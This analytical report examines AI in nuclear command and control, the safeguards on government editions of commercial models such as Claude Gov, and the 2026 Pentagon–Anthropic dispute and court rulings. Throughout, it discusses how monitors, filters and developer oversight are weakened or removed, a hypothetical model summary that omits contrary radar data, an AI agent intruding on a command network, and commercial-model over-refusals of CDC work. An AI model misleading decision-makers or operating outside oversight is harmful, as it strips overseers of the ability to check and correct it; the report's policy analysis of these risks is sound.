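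The Chinese commitment is narrower. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The statement covers only that decision, and it appeared in an unsigned account of a meeting, with no means of verification. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) nevertheless calls it helpful, because it reduced fears that major powers might automate launch decisions and showed that they could agree on the subject at all.

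US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen: through the working of the weapons, through the checks on messages from command authorities, and through the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A president could not lawfully repeal the section alone, but it contains no penalty, no ban on spending and no test that a system must pass. It also does not address the quality of the advice behind the president's decision. The "ultimate human responsibility" clause in the draft defence bill that the Arms Control Association described would presumably cover nuclear force too, but it would not address the quality of that advice either.

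The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, has the widest scope and the least support from the states it concerns. The resolution, proposed by Mexico, "demands" human control and oversight over whole NC3 systems, including those that integrate AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It is still only a recommendation, like the Assembly's other resolutions on military AI.

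The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The eight states that opposed it in the earlier committee vote were Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Six of those eight have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

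The United States explained itself most clearly when it objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general. It said that text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, which considers the US vote against the nuclear text consistent with that outlook. Britain and France probably had different reasons. A UN press release shows that they neither opposed the companion text nor abstained on it. They are also very unlikely to object to human control itself, since resolution 80/23 cites their own pledge with approval. The resolution links the subject to the total elimination of nuclear weapons and makes demands about entire command systems, and either could explain why a nuclear power voted against it.

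### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The Trump and Xi governments have moved towards a broader principle without publicly restating the nuclear one. Before the two presidents' Beijing summit in May, Chatham House suggested that they reaffirm the 2024 statement and go beyond launch decisions, partly to help the NPT review conference then under way in New York. Trump said afterwards that he had raised nuclear arms control and that the conversation was only a beginning. The Chinese account instead emphasised a broader strategic understanding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The NPT conference ended that month without an agreed document.

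The Chinese account of Xi's September visit to the White House affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the dialogue, the channel and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, but nothing on AI in nuclear command.

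The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle would cover a nuclear strike. But this was one official's account in a television interview, and "involved" is weaker than "control" because it includes an officer who presses a button on a machine's advice.

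Neither government has renounced the 2024 statement, but its legal standing is no stronger than before. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself but have made no formal commitment against one.

### A human decides, but on what information?

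Suppose satellites report five missile launches, but the radars that should have picked up the missiles by now show nothing. A language model summarises the data as "five missiles inbound, high confidence" and leaves out the radar data. The president reads the summary, consults two advisers who have read the same summary, and orders a strike.

A human controlled the decision, so the United States has kept the 2024 promise. Human crews carried out the order, which satisfies the principle in section 1638. The British and French wording comes closer to covering the mistake, because the summary was surely "critical to informing" the decision. But even under that wording, an officer glancing at the text and forwarding it might count as human involvement. The UN resolution requires oversight of the system but does not define oversight.

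Davidovic found the same weakness in the kill chain, but it is worse here for two reasons. First, officers facing a nuclear attack cannot pause and look again the next day, as a targeting cell can. Second, nobody can learn from experience how a model performs in a real nuclear attack, so officers would have to rely on exercises and simulations that may look nothing like one.

### More time to decide, or less

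Supporters of AI in NC3 mostly want it to inform people, not replace them. In the non-binding part of section 1638, Congress says AI could help secure early-warning networks and strategic communications and make planning more efficient, which could reduce collateral damage. Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI to assist with early warning while humans keep the final authorisation. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could inform commanders faster but must never decide for them.

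The best argument for using language models in nuclear decisions is that they could give the president more time. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and the staff needs 15 of them for assessment, briefing and transmission, the president has 10 minutes to decide. A tool that saved the staff five minutes would increase the president's time by half, which could allow for a second radar report or a call to the other capital. A model might also detect that a warning resembles an earlier false alarm that no one on duty remembers.

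The General Assembly's resolution makes the opposing case, warning that AI could distort the information around decision-makers, shorten "action and response windows" and produce hallucinations, meaning fluent statements with no basis in the data. It also lists automation bias among the causes of misleading output. A polished paragraph can hide weaknesses in the evidence that would be obvious in a flickering radar track.

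Shared errors are the most serious of these dangers, as an example with invented figures shows. If satellites and radars each wrongly indicate an attack on one day in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. If one model then summarises both sources, and misreads harmless data as a confirmed attack once in 10,000 days, officers who rely on the summary will see a false confirmation about 100 times as often as before, even though the model is more accurate than either sensor. The same effect occurs with any component that sits between independent sources and the people who compare them.

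The president may not get the promised extra time either. A headquarters that can produce options in two minutes may start to expect an answer just as quickly. In a conventional war, faster planning on both sides would also shorten the time between strikes, leaving less time to notice that the enemy is signalling restraint.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports another concern from members of an unofficial dialogue that helps inform government talks. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Rules about a state's own launch procedures would not prevent this, because the system might belong to the other side or to neither government.

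### Three possible rules

A *launch ban* would forbid language models from choosing, writing, authenticating or transmitting an order to use nuclear weapons. A *wide ban* would also bar them from warning, assessment and drafting options. A *disclosure rule* would allow models in those earlier steps if the state declared where it used them and kept a separate supply of sensor data that no model had processed.

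| Rule | Usefulness | Cost to armed forces | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ban | Stops the least likely but most direct failure | Very low | Hardly |
| Wide ban | Highest, if states obeyed it | High | No |
| Disclosure rule | Moderate, and high against shared errors | Moderate | In part |

Governments give up little by accepting the launch ban, because launch orders are short coded messages in a fixed format, which ordinary software handles more reliably than a language model. A rival could not inspect the launch software to verify the ban, because inspection would reveal how to attack it. But no government gains much by cheating, so a promise without inspection is more credible here than in most arms control agreements.

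A wide ban would deal with the misleading summary directly. It would also require governments to give up tools that Congress has endorsed and to separate nuclear uses from other uses, which may not be possible. Warning satellites serve conventional missile defence as well as nuclear command. Presidents read intelligence all year, and a model may have summarised some of it months before the crisis. To comply, a state would have to trace the origin of nearly everything its leaders knew about an adversary. A rival would have to confirm that no model had handled any of that information, which is close to impossible when the same model also runs in ordinary offices.

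The disclosure rule could achieve more, even though it is less demanding. In November 1979, a training scenario got into a live computer at the North American air defence command and appeared on screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the warning sensors, found no missiles and stood down. A president who had only a summary of the computer's output would have had nothing to check it against. Separate data would keep such a check possible, as long as people who can read the data are on duty and have practised overruling a confidently worded summary.

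States would have to pay for the extra staff and equipment, and a detailed declaration could show an enemy what to attack. States could disclose only the steps where they use models, the kind of testing they do and whether they have a separate channel. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins help, because the standards and testing practices are already partly public and an agreement could refer to them. It also considers rapid AI progress a smaller obstacle than people often suppose, since armed forces adopt new technology slowly. That assumption is less safe now that the Pentagon has set itself a 30-day target for fielding new models, although nuclear command will probably adopt them more slowly than the rest of the military.

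A rival could read such a declaration and question it, but could not confirm that the separate channel worked. But a government wants reliable warning for its own sake, so it has a reason to maintain the channel whether or not rivals can check it. Nuclear-armed states could therefore adopt the data requirement immediately and individually, while the launch ban is the better candidate for a joint text.

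The new US–Chinese dialogue would be an obvious place to exchange declarations. Lonergan groups it with confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to be more transparent with each other, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. The incident channel has a more immediate use. If an AI agent intruded on a Chinese command network, an American official could use the channel to say at once that Washington had not ordered it. Beijing would have only minutes to decide whether to believe that, and the decision would be easier if the two governments had already told each other which systems they run and how they would shut one down.

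## How do government editions differ from commercial models?

A government edition is a version of a commercial model that a developer supplies to government customers. It usually refuses fewer requests than the commercial version, runs in a secure government environment and has looser rules for its users. Most importantly, the developer may no longer be able to see what customers ask or to cut off their access.

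The best public evidence concerns Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. It comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic's head of public sector supplied much of the technical detail. Anthropic had a motive to stress how little access it had, because a Pentagon memorandum had warned that the company could disable Claude mid-operation. But the Pentagon, which was in a position to check, offered no evidence against this account. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label on Anthropic (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

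### What the model refuses

Developers train a model to behave as they intend and to decline requests they consider harmful. This training shapes the weights, so the model can refuse even on a classified network that the developer cannot reach. But the model receives only text, so it cannot check whether the user has lawful orders.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had the opposite problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. This may be because a disease agency's questions about a dangerous virus can resemble those of someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and later told the Pentagon that the issue was "almost resolved". Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode against Anthropic. The District Court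 found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model instead of a tailored Claude Gov model, so Claude Gov presumably refuses less. Developers are likely to hear much more about refusing too often than too rarely, because users complain about unwanted refusals but have no reason to report getting help with something unlawful.

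### Filters and monitors

Developers also run separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. On the commercial version of Claude, this software detects in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes.

Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. The government could use the scores to catch an analyst misusing the model for private ends, but they would be much less useful against misuse that the analyst's superiors had ordered.

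### The usage policy

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. By January 2026, the policy for Anthropic's military customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

According to the court, those limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model, so it would learn of a violation only if somebody told it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Amodei, when asked, said he did not know whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the Iranian school. Anthropic wrote in February that, to its knowledge,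 its two remaining limits had not held back military adoption of its models, but without access to the prompts it could not tell whether the Pentagon had respected those limits.

### Where the model runs

Hosting determines who can operate the other safeguards. Once Anthropic hands Claude Gov over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, Anthropic cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The delivered model does not change, so to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon must test and approve before use.

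This arrangement helps legal review because officers use the same version that officials approved, but it also means Anthropic cannot correct a dangerous fault remotely. Only the government and its contractors can stop misuse while it is happening, although Anthropic could decline to supply the next model.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified networks, in which OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind filters the company operates and updates, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI wrote that it could therefore "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, the uses it says it will not allow. It said other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending a new deal that a rival had turned down, but the court's description of Claude Gov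 six months later supports much of that criticism.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company can see and block misuse, but outsiders have little way to confirm this. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the red lines depended partly on technical systems that OpenAI still planned to build. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract. The government has since released part of it, including a section called "System Oversight" with all its text blacked out.

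Cloud hosting only partly limits a model's use in weapons. A model in a data centre cannot steer a drone that has lost its connection, but it can choose targets and pass them on.

### The July 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. According to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, the contracts were meant to develop workflows for AI agents in important national security missions. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

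All four developers agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Planned work under the contracts also included "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The developers would provide their best language models, advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed. Their engineers and policy experts would join military staff in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google would also report on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible use. In return, the developers could receive briefings on military operations and threats, as well as data sets for testing models on military tasks. An amendment to OpenAI's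 contract, dated 27 February 2026, allowed its engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

These terms go well beyond selling software with a few settings changed. They also make it doubtful that the developer can serve as an outside check. An OpenAI engineer at a headquarters might notice misuse, but would be there to help officers use the system and would have to keep the system's work secret.

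The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked at OpenAI, objected that this was a conflict of interest and called for independent assessment. Her objection is good, although an independent assessor would still need the developers' knowledge of their models. The developers' forecasts are useful evidence, as long as the Pentagon does not treat them as the final assessment.

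Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that the work on "autonomous systems" cast doubt on the developers' stated limits. That phrase could cover supply vehicles as well as weapons, so it does not prove her point by itself. It was also too early to draw firm conclusions from the lack of a "System Oversight" section in the Google and xAI papers, because the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks, where such a section would be most likely to appear.

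### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One version of OpenAI's contract provided for the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract did not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

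Some evidence casts doubt on this explanation. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number as the disputed one. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and days later said the document was not the final version. The government promised the correct document but gave no date. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about mission models, but the text beneath it is blacked out.

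The papers are strong evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but they do not show that OpenAI agreed. Two categorical denials are some evidence that it did not, since publication of the real contract could prove them false.

The phrase is also ambiguous. Khlaaf took it to mean "little or no safeguards". It could instead mean as few refusals as OpenAI's other limits allowed, and OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off". The contract language gave no number and did not describe the requests that the models should accept. A refusal rate means little without that description, because a rate of 1% would be a nuisance for questions about fuel deliveries but disastrously low for requests to plan a massacre.

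The request matters most on networks the developer cannot reach. If the filters cannot block anything and the developer cannot enforce its usage policy, trained refusals are its only safeguard that can still stop a user.

### GenAI.mil and its three models

Most Pentagon staff who use a government edition probably use it through GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government followed on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had planned to add Claude too, until the contract dispute.

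The portal passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that it had almost 1.7 million by July 2026. That is more than half of the three million people with access. All of these users were using Gemini, the only model then available. The figures do not separate daily users from people who logged in once.

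All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The level describes how well the hosting protects that data, not what a model refuses. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that when the Pentagon prepares a model for the portal, one agency builds a computing environment separate from the commercial service, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

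OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. The ban on classified data is probably a stronger barrier than their preference, since much of the information needed for targeting is classified. Staff can still use the portal for military planning and logistics.

Some users find GenAI.mil limited. One official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or an email inbox, and that users could not build agents there. But in July the Pentagon's GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access to such tools may vary.

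Public descriptions of the three products concentrate on features. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file handling, projects and custom assistants, according to the Department of War. Grok for Government has fast and expert reasoning modes, and "playbooks" that let staff reuse a way of working, as Lopez describes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for writing. Much less is public about their safeguards against misuse, as a comparison with the classified editions shows:

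| Edition | Setting | Public information on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | National security systems | Trained behaviour, risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, two contractual bans |
| OpenAI's classified edition | Classified cloud | Filters run by OpenAI and cleared staff, by OpenAI's own account |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil | Safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", with no details |
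| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil | Separate hosting and added data security; little on refusals |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | Data security clearance; little on refusals |

The phrase "supporting all lawful uses" comes from OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). OpenAI also promises there that data from the portal will stay in the government environment and will not train its public models. This protects military secrets, but it also means that OpenAI cannot use that data to improve the safeguards on its public models.

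Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now supplies Grok, also have agreements for classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. The Pentagon is therefore replacing the Anthropic edition that the court described in detail with others whose safeguards are less well documented.

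### Should a military model refuse less?

There is a good argument that government editions should behave differently from commercial models. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for a public chatbot, but prioritising strikes is routine and often lawful work in a targeting cell.

The same filter can affect two groups of users very differently. Suppose 1,000 members of the public ask how to destroy a bridge, and ten have a lawful reason. Blocking every answer inconveniences those ten and may stop some of the other 990 from doing harm. If 1,000 army engineers with lawful orders ask the same question, blocking every answer obstructs all of them and prevents no harm.

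Developers already relax safeguards for some civilians. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces blocking for qualifying security professionals, because finding a weakness to repair it looks much like preparing an attack. Armed forces can reasonably ask for similar treatment.

Claude Gov has fewer refusals and fewer checks than commercial models, though fewer refusals don't require fewer checks. Anthropic lost the ability to see or block prompts. Secrecy is a fair reason to keep a company from reading military prompts, and a company is not an ideal judge of military conduct. Khlaaf, who worries about weak safeguards, also objects to private corporations making wartime decisions that are the duty of states.

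The state could keep the check without giving it to the developer. The Pentagon could send risk scores and sample prompts to a cleared inspector outside the chain of command, who could suspend a user's access. The model could still refuse the few requests that no lawful order could justify, such as a plan to kill prisoners. This would address most of the military's complaint about civilian filters and catch some misuse that a commander might prefer to ignore.

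### What safety tests of the commercial model show

Published safety tests usually cover the commercial version, and their results on refusals are a poor guide to the government edition. For example, if testers send a commercial model 100 harmful requests, the model might refuse 90 and a filter might block eight more, so the published result would be that two got through. In a government edition with the same training, but with a monitor that only records requests in place of the filter, ten would get through. If further training cut the refusals to 20, 80 would get through.

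Results from tests of knowledge and accuracy are more likely than refusal scores to hold for a government edition, provided that it shares most of its training with the commercial model. If the commercial model mistranslates Arabic nicknames, the government edition probably will too, unless the developer has fixed the problem. A bad result is a useful warning for that reason. A good refusal score offers little reassurance, because safety training can greatly change a model's behaviour, as Rivera and colleagues' war games showed.

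The Pentagon and cloud providers test each Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier results. Anthropic does not conduct or supervise these tests. The tests are more relevant than any public benchmark, but outsiders cannot judge them without seeing the results.

Developers could narrow this gap without revealing any military prompts by running the same public safety tests on both editions before delivery and publishing the difference in scores. For editions that rely on filters, they would also have to state whether the filters were on during the test and whether they will be on when soldiers use the model.

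## Do developers' red lines bind their own country's military?

A developer's red line binds its own country's military only if the military accepts it in a contract, and only for as long as the military wants that contract. No American court has ordered the Pentagon to respect a developer's limit on military use of a model. The main test so far is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which kept two limits and lost its military business. Two federal courts then gave very different answers about whether the Pentagon could blacklist the company.

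### How developers loosened their bans

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Armed forces could then buy its models for work such as cyber defence.

Google set its limits in a public pledge rather than in its terms of sale. In 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. The principles that replaced them call for human oversight and respect for international law, but do not explicitly rule out any military use.

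Meta opened its licence to US defence agencies in November 2024. Anthropic also made exceptions for state customers. OpenAI had once excluded all military work, but these changes reversed that default. A developer that objects to a military use now has to name that use and justify its objection.

### Limits on uses and limits on abilities

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for capabilities that could cause very serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The developer commits to certain safeguards before releasing a model that crosses a threshold. People sometimes confuse these frameworks with usage policies because both mention weapons, but a usage policy applies regardless of the model's capabilities.

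The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It sets a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

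None of these texts explicitly exempts government customers or contains a rule written for them. The closest provision is in Anthropic's policy, which allowed the company to give "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. An armed force could qualify, but it would largely be monitoring itself because Anthropic cannot see the risk scores that Claude Gov records.

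The thresholds would seldom affect ordinary military work. Asking a model to rank forty lorries as targets falls far short of them, even if the model ranks an aid lorry third. When a model has dangerous abilities, the developer's own government may get it before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials before it gave anyone outside the company access, and later gave access to government partners. The court also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

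### The "any lawful use" rule

For most military work, then, the usage policy is the limit that matters, and the Pentagon set out to remove it. In the strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, which launched the "pace-setting projects", Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

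An "any lawful use" clause lets a government use a model for everything the law permits, whatever the developer's usage policy says. The clause matters most where the law is permissive. US policy does not prohibit drones that select their own targets, so once senior officials have approved such a drone, putting a language model inside it could be a lawful use. An agency might also buy the location records of a million Americans from data brokers and use a model to work out who attended a protest, which US law restricts much less than tapping their phones.

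The clause also affects who interprets the law. Pentagon lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and courts rarely review military operations. A developer that accepts the clause without other limits has agreed to rely on those lawyers' judgement.

### Three days to agree

The Pentagon had already made the same demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering.

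Anthropic defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct it reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It defended the limit on surveillance partly on technical grounds too, saying Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its main concern was that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

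Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

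Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally made the designation, relying on two laws.

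Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He cited Anthropic's restrictive terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its alleged demand for "an approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint about a veto, because a commander would not want to phone a supplier during an attack. But the call would have been to relax a limit, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other say in operations.

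Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid that captured Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

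Negotiations continued after the designation. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it looked for replacements. By September it had moved most of its classified work to other models, and officials expected to move the rest by October.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because cases under one of the laws must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

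In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum gave its dealings with the press as a reason to raise the risk level. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and that no law authorised Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. The procedure was also weak, because Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's regulations assign that job to its under secretary for intelligence.

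But Lin did not make the red lines binding. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means if it disliked the terms.

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

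On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion (No. 26-1049) and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, the majority reasoned that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and could train it not to do something the Pentagon needs. The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

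Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", meaning that it would eventually need new versions of Claude and would depend on Anthropic for them. This is a better argument than Michael's original warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, which the government's lawyers stopped defending in California. But the majority's argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google, and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it.

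| | California court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The government-wide ban, the order to contractors, and the designation under a procurement law for national security systems | The designation under the 2018 Act |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product, with or without a bad motive |
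| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first, since there was no emergency | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

The two courts' readings of the definition are compatible because the laws are worded differently. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' accounts of motive are much harder to reconcile. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy for AI regulation was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Lin was more concerned with the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. The majority's explanation fits the ultimatum, which was over a contract term, but fits less well with the memorandum in which Michael complained about the press as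 well as the terms.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling bars it from ordering those contractors to cut all their other ties with Anthropic, and bars civilian agencies from enforcing the president's ban.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 Act and thought Anthropic did not meet the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly states in its summary that she thought it did.

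The argument depends on the words around "manipulate", which the Act lists after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson therefore read it as covering the same kind of conduct, namely "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes that passage. A supplier that openly states and enforces its limits deceives nobody. Henderson objected that, on the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce terms the Pentagon finds too restrictive poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

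This is the more natural reading of the list, and it avoids treating a disagreement over terms as a security threat. But it would protect developers less than they might hope. According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition. Henderson would have stopped the Pentagon from labeling an open restriction as sabotage, but did not argue that the Pentagon had to accept the restriction.

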